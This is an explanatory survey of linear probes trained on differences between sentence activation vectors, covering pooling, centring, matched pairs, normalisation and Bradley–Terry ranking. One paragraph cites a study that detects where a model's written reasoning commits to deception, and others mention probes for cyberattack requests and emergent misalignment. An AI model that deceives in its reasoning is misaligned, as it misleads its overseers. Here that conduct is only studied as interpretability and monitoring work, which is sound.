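# Difference vectors as inputs to linear probes for relations between sentences

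## Sentence representations, linear probes and relations between pairs

A difference vector is one sentence's numerical representation inside a language model minus another's. Researchers use difference vectors to test whether a model's internal activity carries information about how two sentences relate. They label many pairs of sentences, for example by whether the second paraphrases the first or follows logically from it, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from each pair's difference vector. The method began with vectors for single words. If the classifier does better than chance on pairs outside its training set, the difference vectors must contain information that correlates with the relation, and the hardest part is identifying what that information is.

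### From text to one vector per sentence

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, operates on tokens: words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. A series of layers then updates every vector, and an operation called attention in each layer brings in information from other tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

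Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, write the update for the token at position $n$ in layer $l$ as

$$x_n^{l} = x_n^{l-1} + a_n^{l} + f_n^{l}$$

where $a_n^l$ is the output of attention and $f_n^l$ the output of a feed-forward network, a further computation that runs on each position by itself. The vector $x_n^l$ is the activation vector at that layer and position; much of the literature calls it a hidden state. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 320 of them, all of the same length. In the eight-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 model that length is 4,096 numbers.

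A classifier needs an input of fixed size, and sentences vary in length, so the researcher has to boil the token vectors down to one sentence representation. The two usual recipes, both applied at a single chosen layer, are to keep the vector of the last token or to average over all $T$ tokens:

$$h_{\text{last}} = x_T \qquad\qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

The argument for using the last token's vector is based on causal attention. In most current language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's vector reflects the whole sentence. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that averaging mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, which reflect only a prefix of the sentence.

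The argument against using the last token is that training a language model to predict the next token shapes the final vector to separate likely continuations from unlikely ones, rather than to summarise the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, one about an approved merger and one about a patient in recovery, that both end with somebody calling the matter "done". Just before that word, the same few continuations are plausible in both sentences, so the two vectors may lie close together even though the sentences are unrelated.

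*Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same real-world thing, such as a product or book. It takes last-token vectors from small Qwen3 models before any training on the task and compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For the ordinary and instruction-tuned models, this similarity was nearly useless for ranking matches above non-matches on most of nine datasets. For a version with extra training for text representation, it gave a strong signal on all nine. The ordinary model's vectors may well contain the information too, but hidden by differences in other directions, because cosine similarity cannot pick out the few directions that matter for a task as a trained classifier can.

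*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of combining token vectors as input to a trained classifier, across 17 concepts and three models. The score was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The last token had a mean score of 0.764 and the best method, a hierarchical form of pooling, had 0.780, with plain averaging also among the top methods. The gap between the last token and the best method was wider on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. Most of the passages were 300–500 tokens long and each concept was a property of one passage, so the result applies only loosely to pairs of short sentences. The length of the passages probably lowered the last token's score, since *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token representations get much worse on a sentence-similarity task as the input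 gets longer.

The better way to build a sentence vector also depends on whether one is studying syntax or meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured how much sentences with the same grammatical pattern share their nearest neighbours in the activations of DeepSeek-V3, and did the same for paraphrases. Averaging the vectors of the last few tokens instead of concatenating them lowered the similarity of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and raised that of paraphrases. This makes sense because averaging discards word order, which sentences with the same grammatical pattern share and paraphrases often do not. Using only the last token's vector gave similar results but a weaker signal.

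The remaining choice is which layer to take the representations from. In the same experiments, paraphrases looked dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the central ones. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison over 32 embedding tasks in which intermediate layers often beat the final one. Researchers therefore tend to repeat a probing experiment at several layers. A difference vector only makes sense if both sentences' representations come from the same layer.

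### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activation vectors to predict a label, while the language model itself stays frozen. The usual form is logistic regression. Given a representation $h$, the probe computes a weighted sum of its entries and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the only things that training adjusts. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes the last token of single sentences, gives the standard objective:

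$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i+b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)\big)\Big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The sum penalises the probe for assigning low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength $\alpha$ using separate examples. Geometrically, training fits a flat boundary, the set of points where $w\cdot h+b=0$, to separate positive examples from negative ones.

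The penalty matters because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs has 4,097 parameters, enough to fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one. Accuracy on the training pairs is therefore nearly meaningless, and the probe has to be judged by its accuracy on held-out pairs.

Linearity also makes averaging easy to interpret. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic probe takes the mean of a score $w\cdot x_t$ over all tokens. This mean equals the score of the averaged vector, so a probe on $h_{\text{mean}}$ averages the scores it would give the individual tokens.

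Why accept such a weak classifier? A powerful one might work out the label by itself from raw ingredients in the activations, and its success would then say little about the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe earlier research on syntax trees that used a linear probe for this reason. They also define what a successful probe establishes. A feature $y$ is linearly represented in a given model, at a given layer, over a given distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

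$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(W h(x)+b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance fixed in advance. Change the model, the layer, the data or the exact definition of the label and the answer may change too.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its labels are defined. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on OthelloGPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the stones were labelled black or white, but 99% when they were labelled "my stone" or "your stone" relative to the player about to move. A low score may therefore mean that the researcher's labels don't match the way the model encodes the information.

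A high probe score shows that the information is linearly decodable, but determining whether the model uses it to produce its output requires intervening on the activations. For example, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found only about 12% overlap between the features that a truth probe weighted most and those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

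### Relations and their properties

Everything so far applies to single sentences. A relation between two sentences is a condition that an ordered pair $(s_1, s_2)$ either meets or does not. Three properties of such relations matter for what follows.

A relation is symmetric if it holds in both orders whenever it holds in one. The rule is $r(x,y) \Rightarrow r(y,x)$ in the notation of *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026). Being someone's spouse is an everyday example. The standard example among sentences is paraphrase. If "They arrived at the station" paraphrases "They got to the station", then the second sentence also paraphrases the first.

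A relation is asymmetric if it never holds in both orders. For example, "describes something hotter than" is asymmetric. "The soup is at 80 degrees" stands in this relation to "The tea is at 60 degrees", so the second sentence cannot stand in it to the first.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. Entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another, is transitive. For example, "Ann bought a red bicycle" entails "Ann bought a bicycle", which entails "Ann bought something", so the first sentence entails the third.

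Entailment is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA" but not vice versa, while two paraphrases entail each other. Contradiction is symmetric but not transitive. "The door is open" contradicts "The door is shut", which contradicts "The door is wide open", yet the door can be both open and wide open.

Real labels follow these rules only approximately. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used entailment classifier's judgements satisfied the transitivity of implication in 97.0% of cases and the symmetry of incompatibility in 92.8%. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on mathematical sentences and found that about one contradiction judgement in ten changed when the two sentences were swapped. Labels taken from such a system contain its inconsistencies, so a probe restricted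 to perfectly symmetric answers would lose accuracy because of the labels rather than the activations.

### Separate and joint encoding

A model can encode a pair of sentences separately or jointly. In separate encoding, the researcher runs each sentence through the model alone to obtain $h_1$ and $h_2$. In joint encoding, the researcher puts both sentences in one prompt.

If the two sentences are encoded separately, $h_1$ cannot depend on $s_2$, nor $h_2$ on $s_1$. The model never compares the sentences, so any comparison happens in the subtraction and the probe. A successful probe then shows that each representation contains properties from which a simple formula can recover the relation. If the sentences are encoded jointly, attention can relate the words of one to the words of the other. The activations may then already encode whether the relation holds, and the probe might only have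 to extract it.

Suppose a researcher puts both sentences in one prompt and takes a vector at the end of each. With causal attention, the first vector is the same as if the prompt had ended there, so only the second can contain the result of comparing the sentences. Subtracting one from the other therefore mixes a representation of the first sentence alone with a representation of the second in the context of the first.

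Joint encoding outperformed separate encoding in entity-matching experiments by Zhang and colleagues. After training on the task, models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that encoded the records separately reached average F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 72.5, 79.0 and 81.5. The corresponding scores for models that encoded the records jointly were 83.0, 84.1 and 84.1. According to the researchers, separate encoding compresses each record before the other is available, and so loses details, such as an abbreviation, that may determine whether the records match.

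On one set of book records, however, separate encoding scored more than 20 points higher at every size. In that set, 82% of the matching test pairs combined fields in ways that never occurred in training. Training on the task also changed the weights of all these models, so the gap could be larger or smaller with a frozen model and a linear probe.

Some experiments that subtract activation vectors encode both texts jointly, which can make their results easy to misread. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used a probe to find which of two texts a model rates higher. Their prompt presents the texts as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and ends with a statement that the better one is Choice 1 or, in a second copy, Choice 2. Two prompts that differ only in one controlled change like this are called a contrast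 pair. The probe's input is the difference between the vectors at the final token of the two copies. On a set of chatbot answers, its verdicts matched the majority of human judges with an F1 of roughly 0.8 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). However, each vector comes from a prompt containing both texts and so doesn't represent either text alone, which means the result is not direct evidence about subtracting one text's representation from the other's.

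### Which way round, and which relation

A probe on pairs can be used to determine either the direction of a relation or which relation holds, if any. The first task assumes that the relation holds. For example, given two temperature reports, the probe predicts which describes the hotter thing. For the second task, the negative examples have to include unrelated pairs or pairs in some other relation, and the answer may be a choice among several labels. The probe in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), for instance, outputs a probability for each relation on a list. Only the second task applies to symmetric relations, because they have no direction.

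Research on word pairs has long tested separately whether a relation holds and which way it runs. For hypernymy, the relation between a general term and a specific one ("animal" and "dog"), *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) treats these as separate tasks, "detection" and "direction", with separate test sets. A third task combines them by first using a threshold to decide whether the relation holds in either direction, then comparing the scores of the two orders to decide which direction. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) quotes an earlier system's accuracy as 0.88 on direction, 0.75 on detection and 0.57 on both together. The combined task has three possible answers and hence a lower chance level, which accounts for some of the drop, but the system's 0.88 on direction did not mean that it could recognise the relation.

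A classifier that learns to detect the direction of an entailment can score near chance at telling paraphrases from unrelated pairs, and vice versa. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) trained classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older language model, with both sentences in one prompt. One classifier learned to tell true one-way entailments from their reversals ("shopped in" entails "went to", but not the reverse). On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.9 on new pairs of that kind and 9.9 on telling paraphrases from unrelated pairs. A classifier trained to tell paraphrases from unrelated pairs scored 79.1 on its own task and 0.2 on direction. The 82.9 overstates how well the first classifier learned direction, because a version given only the second sentence of each pair still scored 48.9.

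## What subtraction removes and what it keeps

### The extraction procedure

To train a probe that predicts which of two sentences describes the hotter thing, a researcher first collects pairs with known answers. Maiya and colleagues used 5,000 labelled examples to train most of their supervised probes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which looks for directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty and happiness, typically used between 5 and 128 pairs, but its method doesn't fit labels.

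Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the last token's vector at the last layer. Maiya and colleagues also used the last layer, but tested every other layer on one dataset. Probes trained with labels reached their best performance 40–50% of the way through the network and maintained it up to the last layer.

The last token is an awkward choice if the sentences end in different words. The final vector of "The kettle is warm" comes from "warm" and that of "The kettle is boiling" from "boiling", so the vectors differ partly because the words do. *Representation Engineering* avoids this by placing each text in a template that ends with an unfinished statement about the concept, so that both vectors come from the same word. But the template also prompts the model to represent the concept, so a probe trained on these vectors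 may find information that the model would not have computed from the sentence alone.

The researcher then runs each sentence through the model, stores $h_1$ and $h_2$, and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair comes first. Without the coin toss, the hotter sentence might always come second, and a probe could score perfectly by always giving the same answer. Swapping the members of a pair turns the difference vector $d = h_2 - h_1$ into $-d$ and reverses the label.

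If the two slots still differ systematically, for instance because one always ends in "true" and the other in "false", the researcher subtracts each slot's average from its vectors. Finally, the researcher fits a logistic regression on $d$. A positive score $w\cdot d + b$ means the probe predicts that the second sentence is hotter.

### What cancels

The case for subtracting depends on an assumption that activation vectors are approximately sums of features. Maiya and colleagues split each vector in a contrast pair into features that both members share, features that only one member has, and a remainder. Writing these parts as $s$, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ gives

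$$h_1 = s + u_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = s + u_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

$$h_2 - h_1 = (u_2 - u_1) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

Subtraction removes the shared part $s$. In a contrast pair, $s$ is large because the prompts are identical up to the last word. Two separate sentences usually share less, but subtraction removes what they share in the same way.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives a version with graded features. Each vector is a constant $b$, common to all inputs, plus a sum of directions $v_i$ weighted by how strongly the text expresses each feature:

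$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h_2 - h_1 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(s_2) - f_i(s_1)\big]\, v_i$$

The constant cancels for any pair of sentences, even a badly matched one. A feature cancels to the extent that the two sentences express it equally. If only the first sentence expresses a feature, that feature appears in the difference vector with a minus sign.

Subtraction removes only the pair's average, $m = (h_1+h_2)/2$. Since $h_1 = m - d/2$ and $h_2 = m + d/2$, $m$ and $d$ together contain everything in the two vectors. Without $m$, a difference probe cannot distinguish two boiling liquids from two lukewarm ones, because both pairs have a heat difference of zero.

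A toy example with three features shows the effect. The numbers are invented, and "style" stands for any incidental variation in wording.

| Sentence | Topic | Heat | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle is warm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The kettle is boiling | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The soup is tepid | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup is scalding | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Topic dominates the distances between the original vectors. The warm-kettle sentence is 2.2 units from the boiling-kettle sentence and 6.1 from the tepid-soup sentence, even though it has the same heat value as the tepid-soup sentence. Subtracting the cooler sentence from the hotter one gives $(0,2,1)$ for the kettles and $(0,2,-1)$ for the soups. The topic coordinate is now 0 in both pairs, the heat coordinate is 2 in both, and the style coordinate remains as noise. A probe with weights $(0,1,0)$ scores both pairs at $+2$, or at $-2$ if the researcher subtracts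 in the opposite order.

A bad pairing matches a kettle sentence with a soup sentence. Going from the warm kettle to the scalding soup gives $(-6,2,0)$, and going from the tepid soup to the boiling kettle gives $(6,2,0)$. The second sentence is hotter in both pairs, but the difference vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8, compared with 0.6 for the well-matched pairs.

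The average difference is $(0,2,0)$ under either pairing. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that for equally weighted matched pairs, the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, which doesn't depend on how the sentences are paired. Pairing only changes how widely the individual differences scatter around that average. Pairing the same sentences differently therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants only the average direction, but the scatter directly affects a probe because it has to classify each pair.

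*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies subtraction within a single text to find where a model's written reasoning commits to deception. One of its classifier inputs is a sentence's last-token vector minus the previous sentence's, after both are compressed to at most 256 numbers. Both vectors reflect all the earlier text, so much of its contribution should cancel. Because the sentences are encoded together, the difference describes how the later sentence changed the model's state.

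### Centring each side

Contrast pairs create a problem of their own. Burns and colleagues point out that the two members of such a pair differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The first difference is the same in every pair and may be much larger than the second. To remove it, they compute the average vector $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" prompts and $\mu^-$ of all the "No" prompts, and subtract each from its own side:

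$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

The difference between the centred vectors is $(h_i^+ - h_i^-) - (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, the original difference minus the average difference. Subtracting the average removes the constant effect of the contrasting word but keeps the effect of truth, whose sign varies between pairs because "Yes" is correct in some and "No" in others. Maiya and colleagues centre for the same reason before training their probes.

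Centring matters less for logistic regression when the model fits a constant $b$. Subtracting a constant vector $c$ from every input $d$ changes the score from $w\cdot d + b$ to $w\cdot d + b - w\cdot c$, and the fitted $b$ can absorb the change. The classifier that Maiya and colleagues write down has no such constant, so it needs centred inputs. Methods without labels also need them, because they might otherwise pick out the contrasting word as the most prominent difference.

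Centring can also destroy the signal. If the hotter sentence always comes second in the toy example, the two slots have averages $(1,1,0.5)$ and $(1,3,0.5)$. Centring then reduces the two differences to $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, which keeps style and removes heat. The coin toss therefore has to come before the centring. With enough pairs, the toss also makes the two slots' averages nearly equal, so centring changes little. In some of its experiments, *Representation Engineering* reverses the sign of every other difference instead of tossing a coin. This probably serves the same purpose, since the next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most and usually begins by subtracting the average.

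### How much matching helps

The benefit of well-matched pairs can be put into numbers. Consider one coordinate of the activation vectors that tracks heat, and suppose that the hotter sentence exceeds the cooler one by $\delta$ on average. Everything else that moves the coordinate counts as noise. In a real model this includes topic and style, because features overlap and no coordinate belongs to heat alone. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ in each sentence and let $\rho$ be its correlation between the two members of a pair. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, so the noise left after subtraction has variance

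$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The coordinate of the difference vector averages $+\delta$ when the hotter sentence comes second and $-\delta$ when it comes first. The separation between the two orientations, measured in standard deviations, is then

$$\frac{2\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

Setting $\delta = \sigma = 1$ gives the values below. The accuracies assume normally distributed noise and a probe that uses only this coordinate.

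| Correlation within pairs, ρ | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 99% |

The model is the same in all these rows and encodes heat just as strongly in each, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of pairs. A difference probe's accuracy therefore partly measures how well the researcher matched the sentences, and comparing accuracies across datasets with different matching is weak evidence of which relation the model represents better.

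*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how large the effect can be, though for alignment scores rather than activation vectors. It compares training datasets by how well a direction derived from each aligns with a gradient, using the same test items for every dataset. Subtracting within an item cancels the item's topic, difficulty and text lengths. The standardised difference between two conditions was 0.502 with pairing and 0.0803 when the scores were treated as two independent samples. If both conditions had equal variance, the formula above implies a within-item correlation of about 0.99.

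When the correlation is negative, subtraction amplifies the feature. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give the same expression for the variance in contrast pairs. Truth takes opposite values in the two members of a pair, so along a direction that encodes only truth, $\rho$ is close to −1 and the variance of the difference approaches $4\sigma^2$. For a feature that the members share perfectly, the variance of the difference is zero. This is why researchers can sometimes find a truth direction without labels by applying PCA to the centred differences.

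Difference vectors can also be computed from texts that have no natural pairs. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used unrelated sets of texts, such as answers to medical questions and answers to general instructions. They matched each activation vector from the first set to the one in the second with the highest cosine similarity, then subtracted. The resulting differences still mixed several concepts and stylistic features, which the researchers tried to separate with another network.

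This kind of matching can help find the direction of a concept, but it can't fix a dataset of sentence pairs whose label depends on the pairing. If the label is whether one sentence entails another, giving the first sentence a new partner can change the label. Matching by similarity may also pair sentences that differ little in the feature of interest. In the formula, halving $\delta$ halves the separation, so a dataset of "warm" and "slightly warmer" sentences could lose much of the benefit of a higher $\rho$.

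### Where the cancellation fails

Sentences of unequal length are a common problem, particularly when token vectors are averaged. Suppose the pair is "The kettle is warm" and "The old kettle in the kitchen is boiling", with one token per word. Even if "kettle" had the same vector $k$ in both sentences, it would contribute $k/4$ to the first average and $k/8$ to the second. Subtracting the first average from the second leaves $-k/8$, half the size of the word's contribution to the shorter sentence. Using the last token's vector avoids this effect of averaging, but that vector may still reflect how much text came before it. These traces of length add noise if length is unrelated to the label, but if the hotter sentences tend to be longer, a probe can use length to predict the label.

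Similarly, the shared part cancels only if it has the same size in both vectors. If the boiling kettle's vector in the toy example pointed the same way but were 1.5 times as long, $(6, 4.5, 1.5)$, subtracting the warm kettle's vector would give $(2, 3.5, 1.5)$. The topic component would be 2 instead of 0, even though both sentences are about kettles.

A less obvious failure occurs when the model combines features non-linearly. Laurito and colleagues studied this with pairs of prompts that contain the same film review. One prompt says the review's sentiment is positive and the other says it is negative. Both then end in the same random word, such as "banana" in half of the pairs and "shed" in the rest, so subtraction should cancel the word.

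But suppose the model also has a feature that is 1 when the prompt either calls the review positive or ends in "banana", but not both, and 0 otherwise. (The researchers cite evidence that language models represent such combinations.) In a "banana" pair, the positive copy meets both conditions and scores 0, while the negative copy meets one and scores 1, so the difference is −1. In a "shed" pair, the scores are 1 and 0, so the difference is +1. The difference vector therefore encodes which word the prompts ended in. Centring over the whole dataset doesn't remove this information, because −1 and +1 already average to zero.

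To fix this, they group the pairs by their average vectors $m$, which subtraction normally discards, and centre each group separately. The feature always contributes −1 within the "banana" group, so centring removes it. They tested this on Mistral-7B with two methods that use no labels, PCA on the differences and contrast-consistent search. The latter trains a probe to give confident probabilities that add up to one across each pair.

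| Method | Centring over the whole dataset | Centring within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| PCA on the differences | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression with labels reached an accuracy of 0.94 on the same data, so the truth of the statement was still linearly decodable, and the distracting word mostly harmed methods that had no labels to specify the feature. A second experiment inserted the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice into each prompt. Centring within groups raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.56 to 0.77 but barely changed that of PCA, which went from 0.68 to 0.69.

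Labels don't protect against every non-linear combination. For example, a coordinate might rise with heat in sentences about drinks and fall with it in sentences about metals. A classifier would then need the topic to tell from the sign of the change which sentence is hotter, but the subtraction has removed the topic.

### Normalised differences

Difference vectors also vary in length, and the longest can have too much influence on the probe. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss for a pair is $(p - y)\,d$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the label and $d$ is the difference vector. For a given error, the pair's effect on the weights is therefore proportional to the length of $d$. Badly matched pairs tend to have long difference vectors that contain large differences in topic.

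Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, propose dividing each difference by its length before adding them up. They call the method SAND, for "Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences". All differences must run the same way, from the cooler sentence to the hotter, say, or they would cancel one another. The estimated direction is

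$$\hat\mu \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

To justify this, Nguyen and Leng treat the normalised differences $e_i = d_i/\lVert d_i\rVert$ as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot e}$, where $\mu$ is the central direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood of $k$ draws is a constant plus $\kappa\,\mu\cdot\sum_i e_i$, which is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum of the $e_i$.

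In the toy example, the division reduces the effect of a badly matched pair. If a pair with difference $(6,2,0)$ is added to $(0,2,1)$ and $(0,2,-1)$, the plain sum is $(6,6,0)$, which is 45 degrees from the heat direction. With SAND, the sum is about $(0.95, 2.11, 0)$, and the angle is 24 degrees.

In practice the division may matter less. Nguyen and Leng found that SAND and the plain sum gave very similar directions on pairs for truthfulness and for the pleasantness of a situation, much closer to each other than to the direction from PCA. They suggest this is because a transformer's vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone. SAND beat PCA on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, with an average accuracy of 62.3% against 60.7% over three Llama 2 models. That is weak evidence for normalising, because the PCA procedure, taken from *Representation Engineering*, also normalises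 the differences. The gain more likely comes from replacing PCA with a sum of differences that all run the same way.

A researcher can also normalise the difference vectors and then train an ordinary logistic regression on them. The probe then can't use the size of the difference, which may be informative because a short difference vector is some evidence that two sentences are paraphrases. Normalising also scales up very small differences, so a pair whose difference is almost pure noise counts as much as a pair with a clear contrast.

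## Which relations a linear classifier on differences can express

### One position per sentence

The score of a difference probe splits into one term for each sentence:

$$w\cdot(h_2-h_1) \;=\; w\cdot h_2 - w\cdot h_1 \;=\; f(s_2)-f(s_1), \qquad f(s)=w\cdot h_s$$

Because $f(s)$ depends on a single sentence, the probe places every sentence on one scale and compares their positions, even though it is trained on pairs. In the toy example with the kettles and soups, the weights $(0,1,0)$ gave a scale of heat.

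A linear probe on the difference between two chatbot replies and a linear probe on single replies both rank replies by a weighted sum computed from each reply separately. They differ only in how training chooses the weights, so even a large gap in accuracy between them wouldn't show that a model encodes preference mainly as a comparison. Kirin (2026) drew that conclusion in the first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, after training probes on pairs of replies, one of which a person had preferred. That version reported 84.5% accuracy for the difference probe and below-chance accuracy for the single-reply probe, but both numbers came from errors in splitting the data. In the corrected experiment, the difference probe was right on 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Comparing a single-reply probe's scores for the two replies in each pair gave 60.8%, a small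 enough gap that it could be due to chance.

The split into $f(s_2)-f(s_1)$ assumes that each sentence is encoded separately. If the two are encoded together, the second sentence's position on the scale can depend on the first, so the limits derived below need not hold.

### Paired comparisons and ranking

Statisticians have used the same formula since the 1950s, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model, to rank sports teams, wines and much else from the outcomes of comparisons. Each item $i$ has a strength $z_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

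$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}} = \sigma(z_i - z_j)$$

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item $i$ a strength $z_i$ and predicts which of two items is preferred from the difference $z_i - z_j$. Setting $z_i = w\cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the activation vector for sentence $i$, turns the model into logistic regression on difference vectors with no intercept $b$. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses this form to predict which of two actions people prefer in a moral dilemma. The probe computes strengths from activations, so it can rank sentences that appeared in no training pair. The original model can't do this because it fits a separate strength for each item.

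Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, for example to measure how negative a campaign advertisement is. They fine-tune language models on pairs of texts that human readers have compared, using the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x_h)-r(x_l))$, where $r$ is the score, $x_h$ the more negative text and $x_l$ the less negative one. The trained model can score a new advertisement without comparing it to another text.

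Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained what they call a Bradley–Terry probe on the difference between the vectors of two words or numbers in a prompt. One dataset contained 500 pairs of random integers between −1,000 and 1,000, and the task was to choose the larger in each pair. Averaged over thirteen models and all layers, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 75.0% for an older method that measures whether a word's vector is closer to one set of example words or another. The older method is less accurate because a number like six belongs in neither a "large" set nor a "small" one, whereas a probe trained on differences only has to place six above one and below seven.

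They then applied probes trained on harmless pairs to sensitive ones, and reported that the Mistral model's vectors favour Europe over Africa. The one-scale formula gives some reason for caution, because a difference probe ranks anything that has an activation vector, whether or not the comparison makes sense, and two groups of names will rarely have exactly the same average position on a scale. Their significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats the 100 pairs between two groups of ten names as independent, although the twenty names' positions on the scale largely determine all 100 outcomes.

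Computer scientists came to difference vectors through ranking. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer considered labels that have an order but no units, such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant". They assumed a linear utility $U(x)=w\cdot x$ and observed that it ranks two items correctly exactly when $w\cdot(x_1-x_2)$ has the right sign. Ranking then becomes ordinary classification, with the difference as the feature vector of each pair. They used a support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between the classes.

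*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) applied the method to web search. If a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, the click on 3 is evidence that it looked better than 2, because someone reading from the top probably saw 2 first. The clicks don't show that any result is relevant in absolute terms. Joachims trained a support vector machine on differences between the feature vectors of such results. To answer a new query, the search engine sorts the documents by $w\cdot x$, without comparing them in pairs. Every weight vector $w$ therefore produces an order, though different weights can produce different orders. In one of the paper's illustrations, one weight vector puts four points in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another puts them in the order 2, 3, 1, 4.

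### Cycles and the threshold

Take a probe without an intercept, which predicts that the relation holds from $s_1$ to $s_2$ when $f(s_2)-f(s_1)>0$. Swapping the sentences reverses the sign, so the predicted relation is asymmetric. It is also transitive, because if B is above A and C is above B, then C is above A. For any three sentences,

$$[f(B)-f(A)] + [f(C)-f(B)] + [f(A)-f(C)] = 0$$

so the three differences can't all be positive, and the probe can't predict a cycle. It would get at most two of the three match-ups in rock-paper-scissors right. The argument doesn't require $f$ to be linear. A large neural network that scores each sentence separately and subtracts has the same limit.

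*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from a more general score, the log-odds that one response beats another. This score also changes sign when the responses swap places, because the two probabilities add up to one, but it allows cycles. In the special case of the Bradley–Terry model, the score is one number minus another, so log-odds add up along a chain. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 80% that the soup is hotter than the tea and 80% that the coffee is hotter than the soup. Both are odds of 4 to 1, so the probe has to give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, that the coffee is hotter than the tea.

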